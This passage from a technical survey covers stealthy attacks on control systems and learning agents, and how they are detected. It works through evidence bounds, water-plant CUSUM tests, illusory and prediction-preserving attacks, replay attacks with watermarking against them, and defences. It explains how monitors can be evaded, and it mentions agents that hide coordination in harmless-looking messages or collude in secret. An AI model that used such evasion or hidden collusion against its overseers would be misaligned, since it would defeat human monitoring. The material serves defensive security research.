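With σ = 1, the variance is twice its normal value at β = 0.25 and ten times at β = 0.45. At β = 0.5 it becomes infinite, because the exponential of the squared distance grows fast enough to offset the decay of the bell curve. Lam's condition on extreme damage exists for the same reason.

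In a system with memory, a disturbance at one step also pushes the state off target at later steps, so the limit depends on the dynamics as well as the noise. Russo and Proutiere prove that there is a positive β\* below which an optimal hidden attack exists. In their two-dimensional example, β\* is about 0.373. As β approaches this value, the attacked system approaches instability, and both the damage and the evidence per step increase.

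### How far an attacker can mislead a controller

The same change in variance underlies a bound by Bai and colleagues. Their controller has no direct access to the state, so it estimates the state with a Kalman filter, which combines a model's prediction with noisy measurements. An attacker who replaces the commands makes the estimate less accurate, and the damage is the estimate's average squared error.

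The simplest case, with one sensor and one command, is in Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta's *Security in Stochastic Control Systems* (2015). The controller can check how far each measurement is from its prediction. If an attack multiplies the variance of this prediction error by α and keeps the errors normally distributed and independent, it gives ½(α − 1 − ln α) nats of evidence per step. An attacker limited to ε nats per step can therefore raise α no higher than the solution of

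α = 2ε + 1 + ln α

Bai and colleagues prove that no other kind of hidden attack can do better. Part of the prediction error comes from measurement noise, which the attacker cannot change. All of the increase must therefore come from the error in the estimated state, which leads to the bound

P_attack ≤ αP + (α − 1) σ² / c²

Here P is the normal squared error, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and c is the number by which the sensor multiplies the state.

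In one of their examples, the state doubles at every step unless the controller intervenes. The bound then gives the following values:

| Evidence per step (nats) | α | Error compared with normal | Steps to 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.06 | 1.07 times | 4,605 |
| 0.01 | 1.21 | 1.24 times | 461 |
| 0.1 | 1.77 | 1.86 times | 46 |
| 1 | 4.51 | 4.91 times | 5 |

For small ε, α − 1 is close to 2√ε, so the square-root law applies here too. For large ε, the damage grows linearly, with α rising by about 2 for each additional nat of ε.

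An attacker can reach this bound by adding random noise to the commands. Evidence of the attack can come from a change in the distribution of the prediction errors or from correlation between successive errors. Bai and colleagues choose the noise so that the errors remain independent, which leaves only the change in distribution as evidence. The attacker needs to know only the system's parameters and the command the controller has just sent. Observing the true state as well would not increase the possible damage.

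When a system has several outputs, the attacker can reach the bound if the system is right-invertible, which roughly means that suitable commands can produce any sequence of outputs. For systems that are not right-invertible, Bai and colleagues constructed an attack that came fairly close to the bound in a numerical example.

Better sensors reduce the damage, but only up to a point. In another example, where the state settles on its own, an attacker who departs from normal behaviour by 1 nat per step can multiply the error by about 10.4 if the measurement noise has a variance of 1. Reducing the variance to 0.1 lowers this factor to 5.2. Even a perfect sensor cannot bring it below α, which is 4.5 here.

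The bound concerns the controller's estimate, and a large estimation error can harm some systems more than others. It also limits only one type of detection error. *Stealthy actuator signal attacks in stochastic control systems* (2020) limits how quickly both the false alarm probability and the detection probability can change with more data, and derives a corresponding bound for attacks that keep the prediction errors normally distributed and independent. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) extends the analysis to systems that change continuously. In numerical tests, its attacks balanced damage and stealth better than simpler designs did.

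### Damage and false alarms in a water plant

Engineers usually compare monitors by plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, argue that this is useless against an attacker who adapts, because the attacker stays just below any threshold the defender chooses and the detection rate is always zero. They instead plot the largest deviation that an undetected attack can cause per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. A better monitor allows less deviation for the same number of false alarms.

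For the five-action agent, the square-root law gives a rough version of this curve. If the defender accepts one false alarm every T steps, an attacker can depart from normal behaviour by up to about ln T nats, so the possible damage grows as √(ln T). Reducing false alarms from one in 1,000 steps to one in a million raises the possible damage by only about 41%.

Urbina and colleagues tested the idea on a room-sized water treatment plant. In one experiment, the attacker falsified a tank's water level reading so that it rose more slowly than the real level. The controller stops filling the tank when the reading reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m, so the attacker needs a gap of at least 0.3 m between the real level and the reading to cause a spill.

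They compared a monitor that checked each reading's difference from its prediction against a threshold τ with a CUSUM monitor with an allowance of δ per step. An attacker facing the first monitor can falsify each reading by almost τ more than the one before. An attacker facing CUSUM can use up its threshold once but must then keep to δ per step. Because τ has to exceed the largest ordinary errors and δ only their average, CUSUM restricts the attacker much more.

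The results matched this reasoning. In 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each, the single-step monitor could prevent a spill only with a threshold so low that it caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented a spill while raising a false alarm every 170 minutes on average. But this average comes from only eight hours of normal operation, which would have included about three false alarms.

In a second experiment, the attacker tried to make the water acidic enough to damage the plant's filters and pipes, which happens below pH 5. A fairly simple linear model combined with CUSUM had detected all of the researchers' first, non-adaptive attacks. An adaptive attacker could evade a more detailed linear model and push the pH below 5 in less than three minutes. With the best nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes, but no model prevented it indefinitely. The comparison covered only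 settings that produced false alarms about every two minutes or more often, a rate few operators would tolerate.

The controller can also limit the damage. Urbina and colleagues simulated an attack on the equipment that keeps a power grid at 60 Hz. A controller that responded only to the current error allowed a large, lasting deviation. One that also responded to the accumulated error gradually brought the frequency back to 60 Hz, and the attacker had to stop interfering to remain undetected. The temporary deviation could still be large, and a sudden change of more than 0.5 Hz can permanently damage generators, so measuring only the final deviation would have made the attack seem harmless.

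## Falsifying what the agent observes

In the water plant, the monitor compared each reading with a prediction, so the attacker had to make every false reading follow plausibly from the last. An agent under attack can run the same check on its own observations if it knows how its environment responds to its actions. Even if it has no observations it can trust, it knows which actions it took and can judge whether they could have led to what it sees.

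Suppose half speed raises the water in a tank by 2 to 4 cm a minute, and the attacker wants to report a level 10 cm below the true one. If the falsification begins midway, the reported level falls by 6 to 8 cm while the pump is running, which is impossible. If it begins with the first reading, the controller has no earlier reading to compare it with. The attacker can then keep up the deception as long as each false level is consistent with the previous one and the pump's speed.

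### Small changes that do not fit together

According to *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures* (Franzmeyer, Henriques and colleagues, 2022), most earlier attacks on observations produce sequences that do not fit the victim's actions. This happens because those attacks limit only the size of each change, and the attacker picks each change to mislead the policy at that moment.

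Tiny changes to an image also do not fool a person supervising the robot, because they exploit weaknesses of neural networks that people do not share. To fool a supervisor, the attacker would have to change what the picture shows, for instance by moving an object, and then keep the object's motion physically plausible.

Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore limit the evidence in the whole history of observations and actions. In the 2024 version of the paper, an attack is ε-illusory if

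KL( normal histories ‖ attacked histories ) ≤ ε

When ε = 0, the attack is perfectly illusory. The victim sees every possible history exactly as often as it would without an attacker, so no analysis of its observations and actions can reveal the deception.

This divergence is the reverse of the one in most of the earlier definitions, so it puts no special penalty on histories that never normally occur. With ε = 0.1, an attacker could show the victim something impossible, and so reveal itself, in up to 9.5% of episodes if it kept the distribution of histories otherwise normal.

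### A game with two starting states

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a one-step game. The victim starts in the first of two states with probability 1/3 and in the second with probability 2/3. It observes the state and makes a choice. Its average return is 1 without an attack, 0 if the attacker always misreports the state, and 1/6 under the best perfectly illusory attack. These figures fit a game in which the right choice earns 2 in the first state and 1/2 in the second, and a wrong choice earns nothing.

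The hidden attack works as follows:

| True state | Reported state | Share of games | Victim's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Second | 1/3 | 0 |
| Second | First | 1/3 | 0 |
| Second | Second | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In 1/3 of games the attacker tells the victim that it is in the first state, and in 2/3 that it is in the second, the same proportions as without an attack. The victim chooses wrongly in 2/3 of games, and its average reward is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

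The attacker cannot do better without leaving evidence, because each time it hides the first state, it must falsely report that state in another game to keep the frequencies right. The first state occurs in only a third of games, and the attack already uses all of them. If the first state occurred in only one game in 100, an undetectable attack could mislead the victim in at most 2% of games. The attacker therefore needs the victim to be unsure what it will see. If the start were fixed and every action had only one possible result, the victim could detect any false report.

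Misreporting the state every time doubles the frequency of "first" from 1/3 to 2/3. That gives 0.23 nats of evidence per game, so a victim that keeps count would reach odds of 100 to 1 after about 20 games. The victim learns very little from a single game, because both reports are normal. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained attackers for this game under different limits and found that the divergence stayed close to the limit, while the damage rose until it matched that of the unrestricted attack. They reported that the two matched at about 0.11, roughly half the value from direct calculation.

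### Why a false report has no fixed price

Kazari and colleagues penalised the attacker for each abnormal action, and Russo and Proutiere could calculate the evidence from each substitution separately and include it in an information rate. As Franzmeyer and colleagues point out, neither approach carries over directly to an illusory attack, because the limit applies to the probabilities of whole histories and cannot be written as a discounted sum of penalties for individual state transitions.

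In the game, suppose the attacker reports "first" when the second state is true. If it is honest in all other games, "first" becomes too frequent, which leaves evidence of the attack. If it also hides the first state whenever that state occurs, the same false report restores the normal frequencies and removes evidence. Whether the false report adds or removes evidence therefore depends on what the attacker would have done if the first state had been true.

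The divergence between histories is also harder to compute for longer tasks. It can be split into one term per step, but each term depends on everything the victim has seen and done so far. To work out how likely an observed history is under the attack, the attacker has to average over every sequence of true states that could have produced it. With ten possible observations and five possible actions at each step, there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ different histories of ten observations and the nine actions between them.

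Exact calculation is practical only for very short tasks. Jain (2024), in *Illusory Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the calculation from one time step to two and trained an attacker that greatly reduced the victim's reward while remaining hard to detect.

For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues estimate the divergence from sample episodes. Like Kazari and colleagues, they train the attacker with a penalty, here proportional to the estimate, and adjust the penalty's weight when the estimate exceeds the limit. The estimate overstates the divergence on average, which makes the attacker more cautious than necessary. But each estimate uses only one sample of the hidden states and can be far off, so it doesn't guarantee stealth.

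### An imaginary copy of the task

A perfectly illusory attack can be much easier to build than one with a small positive limit. Franzmeyer and colleagues exploit the random starting position in some tasks, which is equally likely to tilt either way. In CartPole, the victim moves a cart to balance a pole. If the real pole starts with a slight lean to the left, the attacker shows the victim a pole leaning equally to the right.

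From then on, the attacker feeds the victim's actions into a simulation that starts from the false position, and shows the victim the result instead of the real pole. The victim balances the simulated pole while its pushes knock over the real one. Khazraei and Pajic's attacker similarly showed readings from an imaginary machine, but those readings left a small amount of evidence at the start. Here the starting position has exactly the normal distribution, so it leaves no evidence.

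This construction requires no training, but it does not search for the most harmful false history. It did little damage in Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to move forward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect this is because the robot moves its foot in much the same way whatever it observes.

The deception also covers only what happens before the episode ends. A CartPole episode normally stops when the pole falls. If the episode stopped while the falsified observations still showed the pole upright, the victim would have good evidence of an attack.

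### Tests on four control tasks

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their illusory attacks on a pendulum that has to be held upright, CartPole, Hopper, and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. The victim used a detector trained on normal episodes, with a CUSUM rule set to raise false alarms 3% of the time. The detector caught earlier attacks almost 100% of the time but rarely caught the illusory ones.

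An earlier version of the paper, which used a simpler detector, gives full figures for the pendulum. The last column of the table is the victim's average loss of return, assuming that an alarm prevents all the damage in that episode.

| Attack | Episodes with an alarm | Victim's return | Loss after alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | −189 | – |
| Earlier learned attack | 97.7% | −1,387 | 28 |
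| Learned illusory attack | 4.9% | −1,170 | 933 |
| Perfectly illusory attack | 3.6% | −1,205 | 979 |

The earlier attack did the most damage before the correction and almost none after it. The learned illusory attack kept about 82% of that damage while raising hardly more alarms than normal behaviour. When the limit on the size of its changes was cut to a quarter, the earlier attack did about half as much damage, and the detector still caught it 96.2% of the time.

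The correction understates the effectiveness of attacks that work quickly. It treats an alarm at the last step the same as one at the first, even though the pendulum may have been swinging out of control for most of the episode before a late alarm. For irreversible damage, the uncorrected figures are more relevant.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also adjusted the limit ε for each task to match the detector's sensitivity, so the low detection rates show that the learned attacks can evade this particular detector. Only the perfectly illusory attack is hidden from every monitor with the same observations, and it depends on a convenient symmetry in the starting positions.

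All the attackers knew the task's physics, and the perfectly illusory attack used the simulator itself to generate the false history. Each state in these tasks consists of at most 17 numbers. To deceive a warehouse robot in the same way, an attacker would need a convincing simulation of the warehouse that responded to the robot's movements. Small errors in that simulation would give the robot evidence of the attack, unless its own model of the warehouse were less accurate.

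### Whether people notice

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested whether ten graduate-level students could detect the attacks. They first showed the students a normal video of CartPole and one of the pendulum, then a random mix of normal and attacked episodes. For each episode, the students said whether the system was the same as in the introductory video. The question did not mention attacks, and none of the students knew what the study was for.

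The students recognised the earlier attacks as suspicious with high accuracy. They accepted illusory attacks about as often as normal episodes, and the difference was not statistically significant at the 95% level.

The first result is more convincing, because a small study can easily miss a moderate difference. If the students had judged 50 normal and 50 illusory videos in total, and the true rates of suspicion were 10% for normal videos and 25% for illusory ones, a standard test would have missed the difference about half the time. The students had also seen only one normal example of each system and watched short clips. An operator who has spent months with a machine might notice much subtler oddities, though perhaps not after hours of uneventful watching. The study left out Hopper and HalfCheetah because people would have needed training to recognise normal movement in those systems.

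### Camera images and agents with memory

False histories are harder to construct when the victim sees images. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the usual limit on the size of a change with the requirement that each false image be close to some valid state of the environment and agree with the last few observations the victim received. This allows the attacker to change what the image means. Checking only the last few observations is weaker than limiting the whole history, since a slow drift could pass the check at every step and still end somewhere implausible.

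Memory makes it harder to deceive an agent with isolated false images. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, attacked DreamerV3, an agent that combines successive images into a running estimate of its situation. In a simulated walking task, an attack that chose a new change for every frame reduced the agent's reward by only 1.8%. Adding a fixed pattern to every frame reduced it by 23%, and their own attack, which changes its pattern smoothly, reduced it by 26%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from pushing in a consistent direction. Wang and colleagues measured stealth by how smoothly the changes varied and how similar the images looked, so their results don't show whether the agent's own predictions would have exposed the attack.

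### Robots that predict their own future

Some recent robot controllers predict both what the robot should do and what its cameras will see next. A monitor could inspect the predicted views and stop the robot if they looked unsafe. In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) ask whether an attacker can make such a robot act wrongly while its predicted views stay credible.

Their attacker slightly alters the camera image each time the robot makes a new plan. It finds these alterations by trying different ones and observing the controller's output, so it does not need to know how the controller works internally. One version of the attack aims only to change the planned actions as much as possible. The other also penalises changes to the predicted future. The table shows how often the robots completed their tasks in LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks such as picking up objects and putting them in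 the right place.

| Controller | No attack | Random noise | Unconstrained attack | Prediction-preserving attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs actions only | 96.5% | – | 43.1% | – |
| Predicts future and actions together | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 63.0% |
| Predicts the future first | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 67.0% |

The largest drop, from 96.5% to 43.1%, is for a controller that shows no prediction, so there is no prediction-preserving attack to compare it with. For the other two controllers, the penalty weakened the attack by at most 1.5 percentage points. This appears to mean that an attacker can keep the prediction credible with little loss of effect.

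But the penalty did not preserve the prediction very well. When Li and colleagues compared attacks of similar strength with and without the penalty, it reduced the average change in the predicted future from 14.01 to 13.04, or by 7%. The change was smaller in 39 of the 40 tasks, but a monitor that detected the attack without the penalty would probably detect the one with it. Li and colleagues did not run a monitor, so nobody knows whether either attack would have raised an alarm. A heavier penalty preserved the prediction better in LIBERO but made the attack noticeably weaker.

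Random noise of the same maximum size produced over 70% of the unconstrained attack's effect on these two controllers, so much of the loss reflects general sensitivity to disturbed images. The attack was also slow. The prototype took about 3 to 31 seconds for each new plan, depending on how many changes the attacker tried, though that includes time spent collecting statistics. The simulation can be paused for that long, but on a real robot the stalled camera feed would reveal the attack.

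BadWAM also requires less of the attacker than an illusory attack does. The attacker tries to keep the prediction close to what it would have been without the attack, but the images that follow need not match it. Suppose the robot predicts that it will lift a cup but knocks it over instead. The next image, which the attacker can alter only slightly, will still show the cup lying on its side. A monitor that compared earlier predictions with new images might therefore catch attacks that a check of the prediction alone would miss. To evade both checks, the attacker would have to show the robot a cup in its hand and keep later images consistent with that.

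### A sensor the attacker cannot reach

A false history is much harder to maintain if the attacker controls only some of the victim's observations. Franzmeyer and colleagues give the example of a rescue robot whose camera can be attacked but whose internal motion sensors cannot. The false images must then agree with the true motion readings as well as with each other.

Even a poor second sensor can be enough to reveal an attack. Suppose the victim in the two-state game has a second sensor that identifies the true state correctly 90% of the time. Normally it agrees with the reported state in 90% of games. Under the attack that was perfectly hidden without this sensor, it agrees in only 37%. A victim that tracks both signals gains 0.93 nats of evidence per game and reaches odds of 100 to 1 that it is under attack after about five games. With a sensor that is right only 60% of the time, this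 takes about 113 games.

An attacker who cannot see this sensor's readings cannot hide false reports perfectly. A 90% sensor should agree with nine in ten reports of "first", which happens only if all of those games really are in the first state. An attacker who can read the sensor but not alter it can balance its false reports separately for each reading, so that combinations of report and reading occur as often as normal. If the victim continues to act on the reports alone, this lowers its return to 0.75, compared with 1/6 when there is no second sensor. Keeping the sensor's readings secret therefore gives some protection beyond preventing changes to them.

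How much it helps to protect a sensor from falsification depends on what the sensor measures. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained CartPole agents under attack with either the cart's or the pole's true motion protected. Protecting the pole helped more, which makes sense because the task is to keep it upright.

The reward can also act as an independent sensor. Illusory attacks are designed for victims that do not see their reward while they operate, which is common for deployed systems. In the two-state game, the victim never normally earns zero, but under the hidden attack it does so in two games out of three. A victim that could see its reward would therefore detect the attack the first time it earned zero.

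## What the defender can do

A defender can limit the harm from attacks that a monitor misses by keeping a sensor's readings secret. They can also put monitors through harder tests, make normal behaviour easier to predict, or train a policy that still works when some interference goes unnoticed. Each option reduces performance, requires more equipment or causes more false alarms.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the monitor

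McMahan and colleagues argue that nearly every defence for reinforcement learning targets a specific attack, so an attacker can design a new attack for each new defence. They model the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a policy and the attacker then picks the best permitted attack against it. A policy that solves this game guarantees a minimum return against every permitted attack. They also show that when the attacker cannot falsify observations, an efficient algorithm can often find the best defence among policies that ignore past events.

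A tester can follow the same order, training an attacker with full knowledge of the monitor and its threshold after the defender has fixed both. The tester then reports the damage the attacker does at a stated false alarm rate. If the defender changes the monitor, the tester has to train a new attacker, because each retrained detector in Wang and Wellman's market simulation missed nearly all of the attacker's next disguises. One training run may fail to find the worst attack, so it is worth repeating the search with different methods and starting points.

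Testing each agent in a team separately is not enough. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) point out that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, and that agents can hide coordination in messages that look harmless even to an observer who sees all of them.

Combining monitors of single actions, frequencies and sequences can catch some attacks that a single monitor would miss completely. In the five-action example, adding a limit on evidence to the limit on the average score cut the possible extra damage by about two-thirds. But three monitors can raise up to three times as many false alarms as one. To keep the total unchanged, the defender has to raise each CUSUM threshold by ln 3 ≈ 1.1 nats. This delays detection of the mild attack by about 18 steps, which is a small delay given the added coverage.

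### Choosing a threshold by the damage it allows

No threshold limits the total damage by itself, because a slower attack always does more before the alarm. A limit becomes possible if the system can recover. Suppose a crew repairs r units of extra damage per step, and an attack gives k nats of evidence per step until a CUSUM monitor reaches its threshold b. The attack lasts about b/k steps. By the square-root law, the damage left unrepaired is about

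( √(2Vk) − r ) × b/k

where V is the variance of the damage in normal behaviour. The crew can repair everything a very mild attack does, and a strong attack ends too soon to do much. The worst attack does damage at twice the rate of repair and leaves about bV/2r units.

For the five-action agent, an exact calculation gives a slightly higher figure than this formula. If the crew repairs 0.1 units per step and the operator can accept 100 units of lasting damage, the threshold b can be at most about 6.4. This guarantees only that false alarms come no more often than about once in 600 steps. If that is too frequent, the operator needs a better monitor or faster repair, because a higher threshold would allow too much damage. The calculation also assumes a monitor tuned to the attack, so a real monitor would need an even lower threshold.

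Defenders can use potential damage to guide other protections too. *An Impact Aware Defense against Stuxnet* notes that ordinary cryptography makes every control message equally hard to forge, although some forged messages would do far more physical harm than others. It proposes taking that harm into account when protecting messages.

### Extra sensors and overlapping views

If two sensors measure the same water level and disagree, the defender knows that one is wrong, but not which one. With three, the defender can trust the two that agree. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, give the general rule that, to identify q falsified sensors in a system without noise, the defender must still be able to work out the system's state after removing any 2q sensors. Identifying two falsified sensors therefore takes five sensors measuring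 the same level.

Observers help most when they see different things. Two teammates who watch the same action from the same position give the defender almost no more evidence than one. A teammate who can also see whether an obstacle explains a turn may detect an attack that the others cannot.

### Secret signals in the controls

An attacker who controls every sensor can replay old readings. According to *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016), the Stuxnet malware recorded 21 seconds of sensor values at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant before each attack, then played them in a loop while the centrifuges spun fast enough to break apart. Because the readings were genuine, a monitor that checked only whether they looked normal would have found nothing wrong.

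In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed a defence called physical watermarking. The controller adds a small random signal, the watermark, to each command and keeps it secret. In normal operation, the watermark's effects show up in the sensor readings shortly afterwards. Replayed readings show the effects of old watermarks instead.

Suppose a tank's controller corrects each deviation within a minute, so the next level differs from its target only by a random disturbance with variance σ². The controller adds a watermark with variance 0.1σ² to its commands, which raises the average squared error of the level by 10%. During a replay, a monitor that compares the readings with the current watermark gains about 0.052 nats per step. If it is allowed one false alarm per 10,000 steps, it needs about 176 steps to detect the replay. A monitor that checks only the size of the errors gains about 0.009 nats per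 step and needs over 1,000 steps. Without the watermark, the replay would give no evidence. A stronger watermark that raised the squared error by 30% would cut the first monitor's detection time to about 55 steps.

Weerakkody and colleagues simulated a process with four connected tanks. With a watermark that raised the control cost by 30%, a replay pushed the monitor's average score above the alarm threshold, set for a 5% false alarm probability. Many operators would refuse to accept that increase permanently to protect against an attack that may never come.

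Several researchers have looked for ways to reduce this cost:

- *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) chooses the watermark by weighing the KL divergence between normal and replayed readings against the loss of control performance.
- Naha, Teixeira and colleagues limit how often the controller adds a watermark in normal operation. Their best policy has two thresholds on the estimated probability of an attack, presumably one for switching the watermark on and a higher one for the alarm.
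- *Secure networked control systems against replay attacks without injecting authentication noise* (2015) analyses the frequencies in the signals of a system with noisy communication channels, and so avoids adding noise to the controls.

Most of this work assumes a standard controller that minimises an average squared cost. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) suggests this is because the best such controller stays the same whatever the size of the watermark, which makes its cost easy to calculate. The paper begins to extend the method to controllers that put extra weight on bad outcomes.

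Watermarking works only while the watermark is secret. An attacker who knows the system and the commands can simulate convincing readings that include the watermark. Weerakkody and colleagues therefore recommend encrypting the commands and using a cryptographically secure random number generator, because an insider could predict the output of a simple one.

Some attacks leave the watermark intact, such as adding a slow drift to genuine readings. To detect these, Weerakkody and colleagues describe a "moving target", an extra subsystem with its own sensors. The subsystem's behaviour depends on the main system and changes according to a secret sequence. In simulation, an attacker who knew the sequence could shift the water levels considerably without detection, but one who knew only the probabilities behind it was easy to detect even when adding 0.2 volts to the pump commands. The simulated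 attacker did not try to learn from the new sensors. The defender would also have to buy or build the extra equipment.

### Leaving less room to hide

A defender can lower V to reduce the damage that a mild attack does for a given amount of evidence, according to the square-root law. The table shows three ways to lower V for the five-action agent.

| Change | V | Damage for the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
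| None | 2.80 | 100% |
| Forbid the fifth action | 1.98 | 84% |
| Take each of the last four actions half as often | 1.60 | 76% |
| Halve the damage that each action does | 0.70 | 50% |

The last change represents spare capacity, such as a larger tank that makes a wrong pump speed matter less. Faster repair is also spare capacity. Doubling the crew's repair rate to 0.2 units per step would let the operator raise b to about 11.7 without allowing more than 100 units of lasting damage. This would reduce false alarms from at most about once in 600 steps to at most about once in 120,000. Spare capacity costs money, but it doesn't restrict what the agent can do. Forbidding the fifth action does, which would be much worse than the expense if that action is an emergency stop.

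Making an agent predictable can help other attackers. Suppose a convoy can take one of two roads and an attacker can block one of them. If the convoy always takes the same road, the attacker always blocks it, while a random choice gets the convoy through half the time. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues mention a real application, a system called ARMOR that Los Angeles airport used to plan its security. ARMOR is based on a game of this kind, in which the defender commits to a randomised strategy.

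How much randomness helps depends on what the attacker sees. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) studies teams in which some members may secretly replace their own planned actions. If these members see the team's plan before acting, the team can do as well as possible without randomising, but it may need to randomise if they have to choose before seeing the plan.

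The defender can often avoid the conflict by making behaviour predictable only to the monitor. An agent's random choices come from a random number generator, and the agent could share the generator's secret starting value with its monitor. If the monitor also had the agent's observations, it could calculate each action in advance and notice any substitution at once. The behaviour would still look random to outsiders. This method would not expose false observations that the attacker fed to both the agent and the monitor, and it would fail if the secret leaked.

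Predictability also makes it harder for an agent to adapt. If demand for water changes, the controller's best response may be one the monitor has never seen. The problem is worse for agents built on language models. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that such agents need free-form communication to handle a wide range of tasks, although it also makes secret collusion possible. Tight limits therefore suit a pump or a payment system better than an open-ended assistant.

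### Training for partial control

A policy can also be trained to do reasonably well while an attack continues. The obvious way is to retrain the victim against a strong attack, but this can make it worse against other attacks. Training the attacker and victim together may not converge, because each keeps reacting to the other's latest change.

Liu and colleagues, whose attacker controls another agent with probability ε at each step, solve this by making the attacker learn much faster than the victim. Each small change to the victim's policy is then a response to nearly the worst attack against it. In one version, the attacker finds the worst attack exactly before every change. In another, which needs less computation, both sides learn continuously at very different rates.

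The victim's average worst-case return during training provably comes within any chosen margin δ of the best possible. The number of updates needed grows polynomially with 1/δ and the size of the problem. The proof covers policies stored as tables with an entry for every state and action, not neural networks. It can also require extreme settings, such as an attacker's learning rate roughly 10,000 times the victim's for δ = 0.1.

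In Kuhn poker, a tiny card game in which a computer can find the worst attack exactly, training against that attack was the fastest and most reliable method. A large enough gap between the two sides' learning rates worked nearly as well. In simulated sumo, Liu and colleagues trained new attackers against the finished policies with ε at 0.3, 0.7 and 1. The attackers scored lower against policies trained with Liu and colleagues' method than against those trained with three common alternatives, including training both sides at the same rate. The method's policies were also more robust when the attacker's degree of control differed from that in training. But nobody can compute the worst attack in sumo, so a better attacker might still do more harm.

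An attacker with limited control might still do serious harm in a long task, so training is most valuable there. Liu and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attacker can change the victim's return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². For an attacker with 1% control (ε = 0.01), this limit is 2 out of a possible 10 when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.99, it is 200 out of a possible 100, so it doesn't rule out any loss. Counting only the steps after the attacker first acts tightens the limits to about 0.9 and 50, and the second is still half the possible return.

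### Hidden team members

Sun and Wang's learner is designed to make a team perform well without identifying the compromised members. It has access to the team's plans, the rewards and the states, but not the actions the members actually take. Its target is v\*, the highest average return that any policy can guarantee against the worst sabotage by the compromised members.

If a policy guarantees W and actually earns m on average, its shortfall from the target is

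v\* − W = ( v\* − m ) + ( m − W )

The learner can measure and reduce the first part. The second part, which Sun and Wang call the response gap, is the harm the saboteurs could have done but chose not to do.

No method can always remove the response gap. Suppose a team can follow plan A or plan B, and a compromised member can ruin one of them but has never done so. The records look the same whichever plan is vulnerable, so whatever rule the learner uses, it will pick the vulnerable plan at least half the time in one of the two cases.

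The first part does shrink, however the saboteurs behave. Over K episodes, its total grows no faster than about H²S√(AK), where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states and A the number of joint actions, so the upper limit on its average per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. Saboteurs who keep attacking give the learner the information it needs to work around them. Those who hold back may attack later, but they do little harm in the meantime.

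The result is still far from practical. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions, so the bound is useful only after a huge number of episodes. The learner also relies on a planning step for which Sun and Wang give no efficient algorithm.

### Insiders who change their behaviour

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Mitigation of Insider Threats via Off-Policy Learning*, model a team member with a private goal. The insider minimises

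private cost + ρ × (action − cooperative action)²

added up over time. The weight ρ determines how carefully the insider conceals its goal. If the insider's gain were simply proportional to its deviation, doubling ρ would halve the deviation. When normal actions vary around the cooperative one in a bell curve, the evidence grows with the square of the deviation, so it would fall to a quarter. The weight then works like the penalties on abnormal behaviour that testers use to train hidden attackers.

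At regular intervals, the defender in this model adds small test signals to its own controls, records how the shared system responds, and calculates a new policy from the data. It doesn't try to identify the insider or learn its goal. Xu and colleagues simulated a lane change in which the leading car targets a gap of 73 metres and the following car may secretly target zero. The leading car could collide with the follower if its policy assumed cooperation, but it kept a safe distance when it relearned its response.

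The following car could also switch between one cooperative and two hostile modes, staying in each for 24 seconds. The leading car relearned every 8 or 10 seconds. When a learning period included data from two modes, the gap fluctuated more until the next update. The guarantee holds only if the insider stays in each mode long enough for the defender to learn and the system to settle. An insider who knew the schedule could switch faster, and a single collision would make later learning useless.

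### How long each side has to learn

*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* considers an attacker who feeds the agent false states from a learned imitation of the environment. The agent has no model of the environment, but it has estimated the expected return of each action in each state. After each step, it compares that estimate with the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state. It averages the differences for each state-action pair and raises an alarm if any well-measured average is too large.

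If the agent's estimates are off by at most e, the averages stay within (1 + γ)e in normal operation. The attacker's imitation is also imperfect. Let Φ be the smallest difference that its errors make to the expected return in any state and action. Under attack, the averages are then at least Φ − (1 + γ)e, so the two cases are certain to be distinguishable after enough steps if

Φ > 2(1 + γ)e

The defender has to know the environment's values more accurately than the attacker knows the environment. If the attacker interferes only a fraction ν of the time, νΦ replaces Φ. The agent's estimates therefore have to be ten times as accurate if the attacker interferes at one step in ten. Errors typically shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so this takes about 100 times as much data.

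The paper proves that the learning time the defender needs grows in proportion to the attacker's, and that no detector can do better than proportional growth. The ratio depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks, scaling as (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, which is about 9 for γ = 0.4 and about 3,600 for γ = 0.9. Simulations with 1,000 trials for each combination of learning times confirmed the proportional growth, but only in a random walk with 11 states and γ = 0.4, so they do not show that a defender could keep up in a long task.

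If the attacker already knows the environment perfectly, Φ = 0 and this detector cannot catch the attacker, however long the agent learns. The defender then needs something the attacker does not know, such as a watermark or a secret sensor.

### Dividing the work between tolerance and detection

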